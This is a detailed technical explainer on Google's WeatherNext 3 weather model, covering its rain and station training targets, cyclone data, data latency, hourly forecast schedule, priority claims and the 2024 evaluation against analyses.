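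The network gives probabilities for 14 ranges of rain rate, and Google converts these to a single number. Google accepts a rain rate at a probability lower than the median's 50%, chosen so that PARDIG produces each rate about as often as the radar measures it. Taking the median would produce too little rain, because at most places and times the most likely outcome is no rain.

For example, suppose the network gives a 40% chance of at least 4 mm of rain an hour and a 20% chance of at least 7 mm, and the required probabilities are 34% and 30%. The first chance is 6 points above the requirement and the second is 10 points below. If no higher rate meets its requirement, Google sets the estimate 6/16 of the way from 4 to 7, at about 5.1 mm an hour. Google then trains WeatherNext 3 on hourly totals of these estimates as if they were exact, which discards the network's uncertainty.

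Google also left IMERG out of PARDIG's inputs. IMERG is most accurate where the GPM core satellite has just passed, which is also the only place PARDIG has radar measurements to learn from. In early experiments with IMERG as an input, the network relied on it too heavily and did worse against independent data.

The products agree fairly well on how much rain falls worldwide, but not on how it is distributed. The table gives figures from Shalev and colleagues for 2016 to 2023.

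| Product | Average rate (mm an hour) | Share of the globe with at least 0.1 mm an hour | Rate exceeded 0.001% of the time (mm an hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARDIG, near-real-time version | 0.108 | 7.4% | 58.9 |
| IMERG Final | 0.114 | 10.2% | 34.0 |
| HRES | 0.124 | 16.9% | 34.8 |
| ERA5 | 0.123 | 18.2% | 22.6 |

HRES and ERA5 have rain over about twice as much of the globe as PARDIG, and most of the extra is drizzle. PARDIG may underestimate the area, because the GPM radar misses some drizzle and light snow. Precision and recall figures from the same paper allow a comparison with ground radar for hours with at least 0.2 mm of rain. HRES has rain about 44% too often over the United States, 48% too often over Europe and 17% too often over Japan. PARDIG has rain too rarely, by about 3%, 12% and 20% respectively. On this measure, PARDIG is a much better target over the United States and Europe,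 and the errors are about the same size over Japan.

PARDIG also places rain more accurately. For rain of at least 1 mm an hour over the United States, its critical success index is 0.48, compared with 0.38 for IMERG Final and 0.30 for HRES. It beats IMERG Final at about 90% of 36,678 rain gauges worldwide, and the exceptions are mostly high in mountains such as the Rockies and the Alps. The gauge comparison is strong evidence of PARDIG's accuracy because Google used no gauges or ground radar to make it, whereas IMERG Final includes a gauge correction. However, PARDIG underestimates winter precipitation in the Alps relative to summer, and it has no radar training data beyond about 67 degrees north and south.

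Google DeepMind released PARDIG in November, and anyone can reuse the data with attribution. The near-real-time version starts in 2016 and continues with a delay of roughly two to eight hours. A second version covers 1999 to 2023 and uses older satellite images, microwave soundings, and ERA5 in place of HRES. WeatherNext 3 was trained on a slightly earlier internal version, so the public data are close to its training target but not identical.

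The long version underestimates rain in 2001 to 2005 by about 13% relative to later years, probably because there were fewer satellites. If the internal version had the same fault, some of the years WeatherNext 3 was trained on had too little rain in the data. The effect is probably small, because the later training stages, at 0.1 degrees, use only data from 2016 onwards.

### Weather stations and the station head

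For temperature and humidity near the ground, Google combines three collections of readings. METAR reports come from about 5,000 airport stations. Mesonet is a group of dense regional networks, mainly in Europe and North America, with about 15,000 stations in 2024. ICOADS, an archive of marine observations, supplied about 3,000 ship and buoy reports an hour that year. The *WeatherNext 3* paper says in its description of the data that Google trained on all three, but its list of training stages mentions only METAR, probably as shorthand.

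Google excludes a randomly chosen 5% of the METAR and Mesonet stations from training and uses them for testing. It holds out the same stations throughout.

A station can be anywhere, whereas most of the model's outputs are on fixed grids. The part of the network that predicts station readings, the station head, handles this in a few steps:

1. It takes the network's internal values on the 0.1-degree grid and passes them through a small network that mixes each grid point with its neighbours.
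2. It interpolates the result to the exact position of the station, using the four surrounding grid points.
3. It adds the station's elevation, whether the station is on land or at sea, and the time within the six-hour forecast window.
4. A last small network turns all this into a temperature and a dewpoint (the temperature to which air must cool before moisture condenses).

A town in an alpine valley at 600 metres and a hut on a ridge at 1,800 metres, three kilometres away, can lie within the same square of the 0.1-degree grid. If the town is 30% of the way across the square from west to east and 20% of the way from south to north, the model's internal values for it are a blend of 56% from the south-western corner, 24% from the south-eastern, 14% from the north-western and 6% from the north-eastern. The hut gets a different blend of the same four corners. These blends carry information about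 the cloud, wind and air mass over the area, but they can't fully separate two places so close together.

Elevation makes the larger difference. Air cools by about 6.5 degrees per kilometre of height on average, so a simple height correction would estimate that the hut is about 8 degrees colder than the town. That is reasonable on a breezy afternoon, but on a clear, calm winter night, cold air drains into the valley and the hut can be warmer than the town. The station head can in principle learn both patterns because it combines elevation with the state of the weather.

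The same method works where there is no station, because anyone can look up a place's elevation and whether it is land or sea. It can also produce a forecast for any minute, although its training data are hourly. It uses no other local detail, so its forecasts for two sites at the same height, one on a sunny slope and one in a frost hollow, differ only because of the interpolated values.

The published forecasts lose some of this precision. Google's data catalogue offers station-head temperature and dewpoint on a 0.05-degree grid, with cells about 5.5 kilometres wide, and Google uses the average elevation of each cell. The town and the hut could therefore share one forecast, at an elevation that matches neither. Rasp and colleagues found that forecasts for exact station positions scored only marginally better than the gridded forecasts, which may be because they tested on airports, which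 tend to be on flat ground.

In the station output, an individual ensemble member may also be too warm over the whole globe compared with the ensemble average. This error changes when the model draws new random numbers for the next six-hour step, so hourly temperatures can jump between steps. Google fixed similar errors in rain and cloud cover by also scoring the global average during training, but for stations this made the mesh patterns worse.

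Percentiles for a single place are mostly unaffected, except in Antarctica. Estimates of heating demand across a country based on individual ensemble members would be less reliable, because errors that should partly cancel between cities would all be in the same direction.

### Cyclone records turned into maps

A tropical cyclone's strongest winds blow in a narrow ring around its centre, and grid cells about 28 kilometres wide tend to blur them. WeatherNext 3 therefore also learns from IBTrACS, an international archive of cyclone tracks. Each entry gives a storm's position, highest sustained wind and lowest pressure. Many entries also give the radius of the strongest winds and how far winds of 34, 50 and 64 knots extend in each of four directions.

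The network can't easily learn from a table whose length changes with the number of storms, so Google converts the table into maps on the 0.25-degree grid. One map marks where there is a cyclone. Others hold properties such as wind speed and size, and training skips grid points without values for them. After a forecast, Google converts the predicted maps back into a table of storms.

This method comes from an earlier Google model, WeatherNext-Cyclones. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) announced the model's open-source release on 6 August. WeatherNext 3 prepares the data differently in two ways.

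The first change is that Google no longer fills in a missing wind radius with the average of those in the other directions, as it did for the earlier model, because this makes a lopsided storm look more symmetrical. It now leaves the value missing unless the storm's highest wind is below the threshold, in which case the radius must be zero.

Google also interpolates the records to every hour to match the forecasts. It interpolates positions in three dimensions and then moves them back to the Earth's surface, because averaging the longitudes 179° east and 179° west would put a Pacific storm on the Greenwich meridian. It interpolates wind speeds linearly between records, so a storm that collapsed within an hour of landfall would appear to weaken gradually. If a storm weakens from 40 to 28 knots in six hours, the interpolated wind is 32 knots after four hours, so Google sets the 34-knot radii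 to zero from then on.

### How raw the observations are

The rain, station and cyclone targets have had more processing than the satellite images, although the subtitle of the *WeatherNext 3* paper refers to "raw observations". Cyclone records are estimates that forecasters make from satellite images and any other available measurements. Far from land, they often have no direct measurement of the wind. Station readings are the closest to raw, but Google filters them and adds artificial ones. PARDIG is the output of another AI model, which uses physics-based fields as input.

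Google could have made its rain estimate without those fields. Oya, a model by Brempong and colleagues, takes only geostationary images as input and uses the same GPM radar product as its training target. The physics-based fields add information that images lack, such as the humidity beneath a cloud, which affects whether rain evaporates before it reaches the ground.

Errors in HRES or ERA5 could carry over into the target. Training against radar should remove most systematic errors. If HRES is always too moist in some situation, for example, the network can learn to estimate less rain there. A one-off error is harder to correct. If HRES puts a band of moist air 100 kilometres too far north, it may shift both the PARDIG target and WeatherNext 3's own input in the same direction, and training would then reward a wrong forecast. The satellite images limit this problem because they show where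 the clouds were.

The timing of rain gives some idea of how much of ERA5's bias PARDIG inherits. ERA5 tends to start afternoon storms too early. Over the American Great Plains, where summer rain often peaks at night, PARDIG closely matches the radar timing, but ERA5 does not. In South America, central Africa and South Asia, PARDIG's daily peak comes about an hour after ERA5's and one to two hours before IMERG's. PARDIG could be inheriting some of ERA5's bias there, or IMERG could be late. Those regions lack the dense radar networks needed to determine which explanation is right.

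The filter on station readings brings reanalysis back more directly, because Google discards any temperature or dewpoint that differs from ERA5 by more than 5 degrees. The check is useful because some stations have faulty thermometers or wrong coordinates. When Shalev and colleagues prepared their rain gauge data, they found amateur stations listed in the ocean because someone had flipped the sign of the longitude.

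But a difference of more than 5 degrees can also mean that ERA5 is wrong. If a valley floor falls to −18 degrees on a still night and ERA5 gives −11, the filter removes the station's reading, even though station data should correct this kind of error. The problem is worst in steep terrain, where a station can be far above or below the height that ERA5 assumes. Air cools with height, and at the average rate a height difference of 770 metres would produce a 5-degree difference in ordinary weather. The paper mentions no adjustment for height in the filter, so the filter could remove about half of such a station's readings.

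Ship and buoy reports have an extra limit of −20 to 40 degrees, which must also remove some genuine readings from the Arctic winter. Google applies these limits only in training. The tests on held-out stations keep the readings that disagree with ERA5, so the filter doesn't inflate the scores.

Training counts every station report equally, and around two thirds come from Mesonet. Google found strong biases where real stations are few, such as the Andes, the Himalayas and some high-latitude oceans, so it added artificial stations. For each hour, it picks 2,000 random locations and assigns them temperatures and dewpoints interpolated from ERA5 or HRES. These stations make up about 8% of the total, but they are nearly all the model has to learn from in regions with almost no real stations.

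According to Rasp and colleagues, this greatly reduced the biases and made forecasts no worse at held-out stations. The fix is sensible because an analysis is a much better guide to the Andes than a rule learned mostly in Europe and North America. However, in those regions the station head learns mainly to reproduce the analysis, including its coarse representation of mountains. The held-out stations provide little evidence about the result there, because most of them are in areas where real stations are common.

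### Comparison with statistical correction

Forecasters have used station readings to correct model output for decades, and Rasp and colleagues cite work from 1972. In the classic method, a forecaster takes several years of forecasts for one station, pairs them with what the thermometer showed, and fits an equation such as:

corrected temperature = *a* + *b* × forecast temperature + *c* × forecast cloud cover

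If the model is usually 2 degrees too warm at an airport on clear nights, the fitted equation subtracts about 2 degrees on such nights. Later methods also correct the spread of an ensemble, and many now use machine learning.

The station head does much the same job. Google trains it while keeping the rest of the network fixed, so station readings improve the station forecasts but don't change how the model moves weather around the globe. The rain targets, by contrast, shape the whole network from the first stage of training. Google's catalogue describes the surface variables as "calibrated against ground weather station networks", and "calibrated" is more accurate here than "assimilated". The station head doesn't take live readings as input. If a town is 3 degrees colder than forecast at noon, that reading can affect the model's next forecasts only if it influences a later analysis, whereas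 some statistical methods use the station's latest reading directly.

The station head has advantages over the classic method. It works from the network's internal values, which hold far more information than the few forecast variables in an equation. It also applies the same rules everywhere, so it can make forecasts for places that have never had a thermometer, whereas an equation fitted to one airport is of little use in the next valley. Statistical methods that work between stations exist, but they require training a separate model and running it after each forecast.

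A correction fitted to a single station can still be better at that station, because it can learn local effects, such as those of a nearby lake or a badly placed sensor. The station head has no input that identifies the station. It does only a few percent better at stations it trained on than at held-out ones, which suggests that it learns few of these effects.

Rasp and colleagues did not test the station head against forecasts with a good statistical correction. The competing temperature forecasts had only a simple adjustment for height. The results therefore show the gain over ordinary model output, and a weather service that already corrects its forecasts should expect a smaller gain.

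## Data latency: what hourly forecasts gain

How current a forecast can be depends on when its inputs arrive, and for WeatherNext 3 the weather analysis takes the longest to arrive. Better training targets reduce a forecast's biases, but they don't shorten this delay.

### From measurement to forecast

ECMWF makes its global analyses for 00, 06, 12 and 18 UTC. According to ECMWF's delivery schedule, users receive them at 05:40, 11:40, 17:40 and 23:40. The newest analysis is 5 hours 40 minutes old when it arrives and 11 hours 40 minutes old just before the next one replaces it. Rasp and colleagues round this range to 6 to 12 hours. Google's satellite mosaic is ready about one hour after the satellites take the images.

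These timestamps make the difference look somewhat larger than it is. ECMWF centres each assimilation window on the time of the analysis, so the 06 UTC analysis uses observations up to 09 UTC. Its newest observations are only 2 hours 40 minutes old when the analysis reaches users.

The 14 UTC run described earlier relies on the 06 UTC analysis and on images up to 13 UTC. With the delivery times that ECMWF and Google publish, its history looks like this:

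| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:00 | Time stamped on the analysis |
| 08:00 | Nominal initialization of the forecast |
| 09:00 | Last observations that the analysis uses |
| 11:40 | ECMWF delivers the analysis |
| 13:00 | Satellites take the newest images |
| 14:00 | The newest mosaic is ready and the model can run |
| 15:10 | Google aims to deliver the forecast |

By 15:10, the first seven hours of the forecast are in the past. The images cover five of those hours, including four for which the analysis had no observations. The newest image is about one hour old when the model starts, but 2 hours 10 minutes old when someone reads the forecast at 15:10.

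Unlike WeatherNext 3, WeatherNext 2 starts from analyses without any satellite images. Google aims to deliver each WeatherNext 2 forecast 6 hours 50 minutes after nominal initialization, when the newest observations behind it are 3 hours 50 minutes old. Those observations are 9 hours 50 minutes old just before the next forecast comes out. With WeatherNext 3, the newest images behind the latest available forecast are never more than 3 hours 45 minutes old if Google keeps to its schedule.

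This large improvement applies only to what geostationary satellites can observe. Measurements from balloons, aircraft and microwave instruments still reach the model through the analysis. The newest of these measurements in the latest WeatherNext 3 forecast are between 4 hours 45 minutes and 10 hours 45 minutes old. They are about an hour older than in WeatherNext 2 because the runs that use a new analysis take longer to become available.

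Ars Technica called the use of satellite data the biggest change in WeatherNext 3 and reported that it shortens the lag before a new forecast. The lag is shorter only for fast-moving clouds and has grown slightly for everything else.

### The different latency figures

The *WeatherNext 3* paper gives several latencies that seem to conflict. They mostly measure different intervals:

| Figure | What it counts |
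|---|---|
| About 1 hour | From the newest satellite images to the finished mosaic |
| 3 hours | From the last observations in an analysis to its publication |
| 5 hours | From the time stamped on an analysis to its arrival, rounded down from 5 hours 40 minutes |
| 6 hours | From nominal initialization until all the inputs are ready |
| 7 hours | From nominal initialization until users can get the forecast |

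The paper also gives 5 hours as the smallest gap between the newest image and the newest analysis. At 12 UTC, the newest image is from 11 UTC and the newest analysis is from 06 UTC. At 17 UTC, the newest image is from 16 UTC, but the 12 UTC analysis hasn't arrived, so the newest analysis is still from 06 UTC and the gap is 10 hours.

The 6-hour latency depends on when the images arrive as well as the analysis. Each forecast uses images up to five hours after its nominal initialization, and the last of these takes another hour to arrive. For example, the 06 UTC analysis is available at 11:40 UTC, but the 11 UTC mosaic doesn't arrive until 12 UTC. Google could start the run earlier by leaving out the last image, but the forecast would lose its newest information.

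The six-hour lag that Google attributes to physics-based models also affects the analysis that WeatherNext 3 uses.

### Hourly and six-hourly starts compared

To measure the benefit of hourly forecasts, Rasp and colleagues compared two schedules for the same trained model, one starting a forecast every hour and the other only at 00, 06, 12 and 18 UTC. They counted lead time from when a forecast is used instead of from its nominal initialization, and assumed that every forecast becomes available after 7 hours.

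Suppose someone at 16 UTC wants to know whether it will rain at 18 UTC, an operational lead time of two hours. With hourly starts, the newest available forecast has a nominal initialization of 09 UTC, so the model must forecast nine hours ahead. That run uses a three-hour HRES forecast from the 06 UTC analysis and images from 09 to 14 UTC. With six-hourly starts, the newest forecast is from 06 UTC, so the model must forecast 12 hours ahead, three hours more than with hourly starts.

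The advantage depends on the time of day:

| Time of use (UTC) | Newest hourly start | Newest six-hourly start | Advantage (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 06 | 06 | 0 |
| 14 | 07 | 06 | 1 |
| 15 | 08 | 06 | 2 |
| 16 | 09 | 06 | 3 |
| 17 | 10 | 06 | 4 |
| 18 | 11 | 06 | 5 |

At 19 UTC the forecast from 12 UTC becomes available on both schedules, and the cycle begins again. The average advantage is 2.5 hours, which the paper gives as roughly 3. Someone who checks the forecast at the same time every day gets the same advantage every day. In Nairobi, three hours ahead of UTC, the advantage is the full five hours at 9 a.m. and zero at 10 a.m.

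The researchers used the CRPS to score hourly rain totals from the PARDIG output against IMERG for 2024. Starting forecasts every hour instead of every six hours improved them by the equivalent of 2 to 3 hours of lead time, so a rain forecast for six hours ahead was about as good as one for three or four hours ahead on the six-hourly schedule.

The score improved most at short lead times, which makes sense because rain forecasts get worse quickly at first and more slowly later. Data that is three hours newer can include a thunderstorm that had not formed when the older data was collected, but a rain forecast for 120 hours ahead is about as accurate as one for 123 hours ahead.

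WeatherNext 3 was trained on IMERG, so IMERG isn't an independent reference for it. This matters less here than in a comparison with another group's model, because both schedules use the same network and benefit equally from that training. The comparison also covers only rain, which is a more important limitation. Starting forecasts from newer data should help less with variables that change slowly, such as the pressure pattern over a continent, but the paper gives no figures for them.

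Both schedules use satellite images. The six-hourly run from 06 UTC, for example, has images up to 11 UTC. The comparison therefore measures the value of starting forecasts more often. It can't show how much worse the model would be without images, and Google has not reported testing such a version.

Comparing the runs from 06 and 11 UTC provides indirect evidence that newer images help. Both runs depend on the 06 UTC analysis, and the only new observations in the later run are five more hours of images. HRES forecasts supply the rest of the atmospheric state up to 11 UTC. Most of the gain probably comes from the images, though some could come from HRES if its physics-based model is more accurate than the network over the first few hours. Google could separate the two effects by running the hourly forecasts without the newest images.

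If forecasts started between analyses were as good as those started from an analysis at the same nominal lead time, the average gain would be 2.5 hours. The measured gain is 2 to 3 hours, so starting from a short HRES forecast instead of a true analysis seems to do little harm to rain forecasts. That range is too coarse to rule out a small loss.

### What the hourly service delivers

The 20 shorter runs each day extend 48 hours from nominal initialization, so they cover just under 41 hours ahead by the time they come out. That is enough for planning tomorrow's work on a building site. Anyone checking Saturday's weather on Tuesday has to rely on the four main runs, from 00, 06, 12 and 18 UTC, which extend 15 days.

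The shorter runs also contain fewer variables. Google publishes temperature, wind and humidity at higher levels of the atmosphere only from the main runs, so the hourly schedule doesn't help an airline that wants winds at cruising height.

For the main runs, WeatherNext 3 is slower than its predecessor. Google's delivery targets for forecasts from 00 UTC are compared here with ECMWF's schedule:

| Forecast from 00 UTC | Delivery (UTC) |
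|---|---|
| ENS and AIFS ENS, first day | 06:40 to 06:44 |
| ENS and AIFS ENS, complete to day 15 | 07:40 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 06:50 |
| WeatherNext 3 | 07:45 |

Google's delivery times are for Cloud Storage, its service for downloading the full ensemble. Summary statistics in Google's BigQuery and Earth Engine services come out 25 minutes later for the main runs and 15 minutes later for the others. Delivery times usually vary by about 15 minutes and occasionally by an hour or more.

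WeatherNext 3 forecasts are available 55 minutes later than WeatherNext 2's, and waiting for the last satellite image explains only about 20 of those minutes. The rest may be due to the larger network and the much larger output. ECMWF's ensemble forecasts from 00 and 12 UTC are also available slightly earlier than WeatherNext 3's. However, ECMWF's ensemble runs from 06 and 18 UTC stop after six days, so WeatherNext 3 provides twice as many 15-day ensemble forecasts a day.

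These delivery times slightly change the advantage of hourly starts. The run from 09 UTC is due at 16:10, so the person looking at 16:00 would still have the run from 08 UTC, which reduces the advantage from three hours to two. But the shorter runs come out 35 minutes sooner after nominal initialization than the main runs do. Averaged over the day, a user who takes every run has a forecast about 3 hours newer than one who takes only the main runs, compared with 2.5 hours in Google's test.

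The newest forecast can still depend on an analysis that is nearly 14 hours old. The run from 11 UTC uses the 06 UTC analysis, comes out at 18:10 and remains the newest forecast until 19:45. By then ECMWF has published its 12 UTC analysis, but the first WeatherNext 3 forecast to use it has not yet come out.

Faster computers would do little to shorten these delays, because each ensemble member takes 6.3 minutes on four chips, which is short compared with the wait for inputs. Google's *Benefits and limitations* also puts the time at minutes, but on a single chip. An ECMWF prototype avoids most of that wait by starting from observations within minutes, without an analysis.

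Saving computing time is a more plausible reason for the 48-hour limit. A 15-day forecast takes 60 six-hour steps, and a 48-hour forecast takes eight. If computing time is proportional to the number of steps, the four main runs need about 108 chip-hours a day for all 64 members, and the other 20 runs add about 72. Extending every run to 15 days would raise the daily total from 180 to about 645 chip-hours. Most of that extra computing would bring little improvement, because starting from more recent data helps most early in the forecast.

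Outside researchers can check part of this. Google's public archive has hourly starts from 2026, but only eight starts a day for 2024 and 2025, so they can't use it to repeat the full hourly comparison for 2024. Google's *WeatherNext forecasts on Earth Engine* lists a timestamp for when each forecast became available. Researchers could use this to replace the assumed 7-hour latency with the delays users experienced.

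### Was it the first?

Google DeepMind's product page wrongly describes *WeatherNext 3* as "the first global weather model that generates forecasts every hour of the day". The technical paper's wording is more careful, contrasting the hourly schedule with that of "traditional global models".

The term "hourly forecasts" can mean that a model starts a new forecast every hour, or that it starts less often but gives the weather for each hour ahead. The *EPT-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that the company Jua launched in March 2023 as the first global AI model to produce native hourly forecasts, but this refers to hourly time steps. ECMWF's physics-based forecasts had hourly steps out to 90 hours by 2018. Google's claim is about hourly starts, so neither contradicts it.

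Weather services have long started regional forecasts every hour. The American High-Resolution Rapid Refresh model does this for the United States, forecasting up to 48 hours ahead. NOAA designed a newer regional model, the Rapid Refresh Forecast System, with a schedule much like Google's. In January, ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026) described it as a prototype due to enter service during the year. The article said it would forecast 18 hours ahead for North America every hour, and 60 hours ahead four times a day. Frequent starts take less computing when the region is small, and local radar provides fresh observations. These systems are precedents for hourly starts, though only at a regional scale.

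The clearest global precedent is GRAF, a physics-based model from IBM and The Weather Company, which IBM then owned. The Weather Company's *New Modeling System GRAF Offers More Timely and Precise Local Forecasts* (2019) announced its worldwide launch on 14 November 2019, with hourly updates, forecasts up to 12 hours ahead and grid spacing as fine as 3 kilometres. The Weather Company's brochure *Global High-Resolution Atmospheric Forecasting (GRAF)* (2024) still listed hourly updates. GRAF's forecasts covered a much shorter period than WeatherNext 3's, but Google did not include forecast length in its claim.

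WeatherNext 3 was also not the first AI model to do this. On 1 December 2025, WindBorne's *WeatherMesh-5c Release Notes* (2025) introduced a global model that ran every 20 minutes with the latest observations, including data from the company's own balloons. WindBorne called it the first continuously updated global weather model, but that claim is also doubtful if hourly updates count as continuous.

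WeatherMesh-6, which WindBorne released in June 2026, is even closer to WeatherNext 3. WindBorne lists a new forecast every hour, a 15-day horizon, 128 ensemble members and a data latency of about one hour. The model also uses geostationary satellite data. Google's researchers cite it in their paper, so they knew of it by the September release.

One could object to counting WeatherMesh-6 because its hourly runs might be seen as successive refinements of four forecasts a day. WindBorne ties each run to 00, 06, 12 or 18 UTC and reports that accuracy improves with each one. But Google's hourly runs also depend on four analyses a day, and the objection doesn't apply to GRAF.

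## The 2024 test scored against analyses

Rasp and colleagues measured the quality of forecasts made from newer inputs over the whole of 2024. They used a version of WeatherNext 3 trained on data to the end of 2023 and started forecasts at 00 and 12 UTC each day. They compared these with forecasts from a version of WeatherNext 2 that had the same cut-off date, or from ENS for variables that WeatherNext 2 doesn't predict.

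The test used the HRES analysis as the reference and the CRPS as the score. For example, a five-day forecast from 00 UTC on 1 March was scored against the analysis for 00 UTC on 6 March. Lead times count from nominal initialization, which gives WeatherNext 3 an advantage because its newest images are two hours newer than any data used in WeatherNext 2's forecast. This fairly reflects live use, except that WeatherNext 3's main forecasts also come out almost an hour later.

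The ENS data had minor flaws. The researchers downloaded only 48 of its members and used the fair CRPS to compensate for the missing ones. Some of the forecasts came from an archive that stores them at reduced resolution. The researchers estimate that this adds about 0.02 degrees to the temperature error, but the gap between ENS and WeatherNext 3 is generally much larger.

### Results by variable

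WeatherNext 3 beat WeatherNext 2 on most upper-air variables, with roughly 5% lower error in the medium range. The researchers equate this to six more hours of useful forecast, because errors at that range grow by about 5% every six hours. WeatherNext 3's forecast for 120 hours ahead is therefore about as good as WeatherNext 2's for 114. WeatherNext 3's forecasts are delivered later, which reduces the user's gain to about five hours.

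Physics-based forecasts have historically gained about one day of lead time per decade, according to work that the *WeatherNext 3* paper cites. At that rate, a six-hour gain would have taken two and a half years. Google published WeatherNext 2 little more than a year before WeatherNext 3.

The largest upper-air gains were in humidity at middle and upper levels.

WeatherNext 3 also did better than WeatherNext 2 on every surface variable the two models share, most of all on temperature at two metres. Part of this improvement comes from the grid, because the researchers scored surface variables at 0.1 degrees and had to interpolate WeatherNext 2's 0.25-degree forecasts. At 0.3 degrees east, for example, the interpolated forecast combines 80% of the value at 0.25 with 20% of the value at 0.5, so it misses the effect of any ridge or coastline in between.

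The two grids share points every half degree. These make up one in 25 of the finer grid's points and need no interpolation. WeatherNext 3 still scored better there, but by a smaller margin. Interpolation had lowered WeatherNext 2's scores most for temperature and sea-level pressure at short lead times. The finer grid benefits users, but it isn't evidence that WeatherNext 3 predicts the movement of weather systems any better. The scores at the shared points are a better guide to how well it predicts that movement.

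WeatherNext 3 beat ENS on all the tested variables that WeatherNext 2 lacks, including cloud cover and sunlight. Google also trained the model to predict direct sunlight under a clear sky, but found those forecasts much worse than expected and left the variable out of both the test and the live service.

### The weakness at six hours

WeatherNext 3 did worse than WeatherNext 2 on some variables at a lead time of 6 hours, and occasionally at 12. Rasp and colleagues don't know why, and write that finding out would take further experiments. They say it has little practical effect, because a forecast takes about seven hours to reach users and nobody uses the six-hour forecast.

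That answer works for the 6-hour forecast but not for the 12-hour one. Google aims to deliver its main forecasts 7 hours 45 minutes after nominal initialization. At that point, the 12-hour forecast is for a time still more than four hours away, so it could well be useful to someone planning an afternoon outdoors.

The result is also odd because the satellite images cover most of the first six hours, where they should help most. One possible explanation is that the newer network fits each analysis variable a little less closely because it has to predict much more in that step, including hourly surface fields, rain estimates and the images themselves.

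The early weakness doesn't seem to carry over to later forecasts. WeatherNext 3 makes its 12-hour forecast from its own 6-hour forecast, so if the first step had lost important information about the weather, later steps should be worse too, but the model is ahead on most variables at longer lead times. This is a better defence than the point about latency, though the cause of the weakness is still unknown.

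### How much the satellite images contribute

The humidity result is the best sign in this test that the images help. Two of the 11 channels respond mainly to water vapour. *georad processing 1.3*, a Canadian government document on processing such measurements, gives the water-vapour channel's main range as 250 to 550 hectopascals, or roughly 5 to 10 kilometres up. Köpken, in an early ECMWF paper on using these measurements directly, described them as valuable for humidity in the upper troposphere, the higher part of the layer where weather happens. The gain is therefore about where one would expect it if the network had learned to use those channels.

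Rasp and colleagues write only that the gain "hints at" information from the images, and that caution seems right. ECMWF already assimilates water-vapour measurements from geostationary satellites, so WeatherNext 2 gets some of the same information through the analysis. Humidity also varies over short distances and changes quickly, so any improvement to the network may help humidity forecasts more than forecasts of other variables.

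Google changed much besides the images between WeatherNext 2 and WeatherNext 3. The new model has a larger network, finer grids and new training targets. Its training data start 20 years earlier and include forecasts starting from every hour of ERA5. It also represents uncertainty differently, using two trained copies and dropout instead of four trained copies. This can change the CRPS even if the average forecast stays the same.

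Changes of this kind can easily produce a 5% gain. Google's own benchmark summary shows WeatherNext 2 performing about 10 to 20% better than its predecessor, WeatherNext Gen, even though neither model takes satellite images as input.

The newness of the images alone probably explains well under five of the six hours gained. If the images contained everything that an analysis for 05 UTC would, a forecast from 00 UTC would in effect start five hours later. But they contain far less; for example, they don't measure wind directly. They might also correct errors in the 00 UTC analysis itself, so five hours isn't a strict limit on what they could add.

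Agrawal and colleagues removed only the geostationary images from Google's 12-hour rain model, which is a cleaner test of the images' effect than their comparison with a version trained on HRES data alone. The critical success index for the current rain rate fell by about 0.03 to 0.05, but removing the images had little effect on the later hours of the forecast. Removing the HRES data did the most harm beyond six hours.

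In *Prithvi-Precip*, Pfreundschuh, Kummerow and colleagues (2026) trained a global rain model with each kind of input hidden in 20% of cases, so that it could work without that input. They then ran the model with and without satellite measurements. The measurements helped most up to about 40 hours ahead, especially in the tropics and subtropics. They added very little over the United States, probably because the reanalysis that the model starts from already includes many observations there. That reanalysis, NASA's MERRA-2, uses a simpler assimilation method than ECMWF's, and the satellite input included microwave instruments. Both differences suggest that satellite images would add less to WeatherNext 3 than the measurements added to this model.

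Neither study covers upper-air humidity or temperature. But if the results for those are at all like the results for rain, the images help mainly in the first day or two, and most of the 5% medium-range gain comes from something else.

### The missing experiment

Google could settle this by training versions of WeatherNext 3 that each differ from the full model in one respect, then scoring them all on 2024:

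| Version | Change from the full model | What the difference in score would measure |
|---|---|---|
| No images as input | Satellite channels blank at the start of every forecast, but still a training target | The value of the images themselves |
| No images at all | Satellite channels also removed from the targets | With the version above, the value of learning to forecast images |
| No late images | Only images up to the nominal initialization | The value of newer images |
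| Smaller network | The size of WeatherNext 2's | The value of a larger network |
| Less history | ERA5 from 1979, at six-hour intervals | The value of more training data |
| Coarser grids | All variables at 0.25 degrees | The value of finer grids |

The first version matters most. The images would account for nearly all of the humidity gain if that version's humidity forecasts fell back to about WeatherNext 2's level, and for none of it if they were as good as the full model's.

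Each version would need more than one training run, because networks trained from different random starting points can differ slightly in skill, and the total gain is only about 5%. The separate contributions also may not add up to that total. If a small network can't make much use of the images, for example, part of the gain would depend on having both the images and a larger network.

Blanking out the images in the finished model would take less compute, but it would probably exaggerate their value. The last training stages use only years with images, so the network has learned to rely on them. A version trained without images would have learned to extract more information from the analysis.

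Lack of compute is unlikely to prevent a test of the humidity result. The two copies of the full model took under 14 chip-years to train, and the test could stop before the 0.1-degree stages because upper-air variables are on the 0.25-degree grid.

### The analysis as a reference

Even a complete set of such experiments would be affected by errors in the analysis used as the reference. Suppose the analysis is consistently too moist over part of the tropical Pacific, giving a relative humidity of 60% where the true value is 50%. A model that forecasts the true value would be scored as 10 percentage points too dry, while one that forecasts 60% would get a perfect score.

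The humidity values WeatherNext 3 was trained to predict also came from analyses, so the images can help it predict where moist air will go, but they can't help it correct for an analysis that is too moist. The humidity gain is strictly an improvement in predicting ECMWF's humidity analysis. That should usually mean better forecasts of the real humidity too, but this test can't confirm it.

The same problem is worse for cloud cover and sunlight. HRES only approximates clouds, and its sunlight totals, like its rain totals, come from a short forecast. WeatherNext 3 beat ENS at predicting these HRES values, which isn't the same as predicting how sunny it actually was.

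Several recent papers criticise the usual practice of scoring AI forecasts against analyses or reanalyses. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) points out that both contain errors. *MAUSAM* (2025), a study of seven AI models during the South Asian monsoon, calls it "circular" to test models against the model data they learned from, and uses weather stations, rain gauges and satellites instead. According to *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), the usual practice unfairly favours AI models over physics-based ones, which aren't designed to reproduce one particular estimate of the atmosphere. It also objects to scoring AI models with the error measure they were trained on. Google trained WeatherNext 3 to minimize the CRPS and also used the CRPS to score it.

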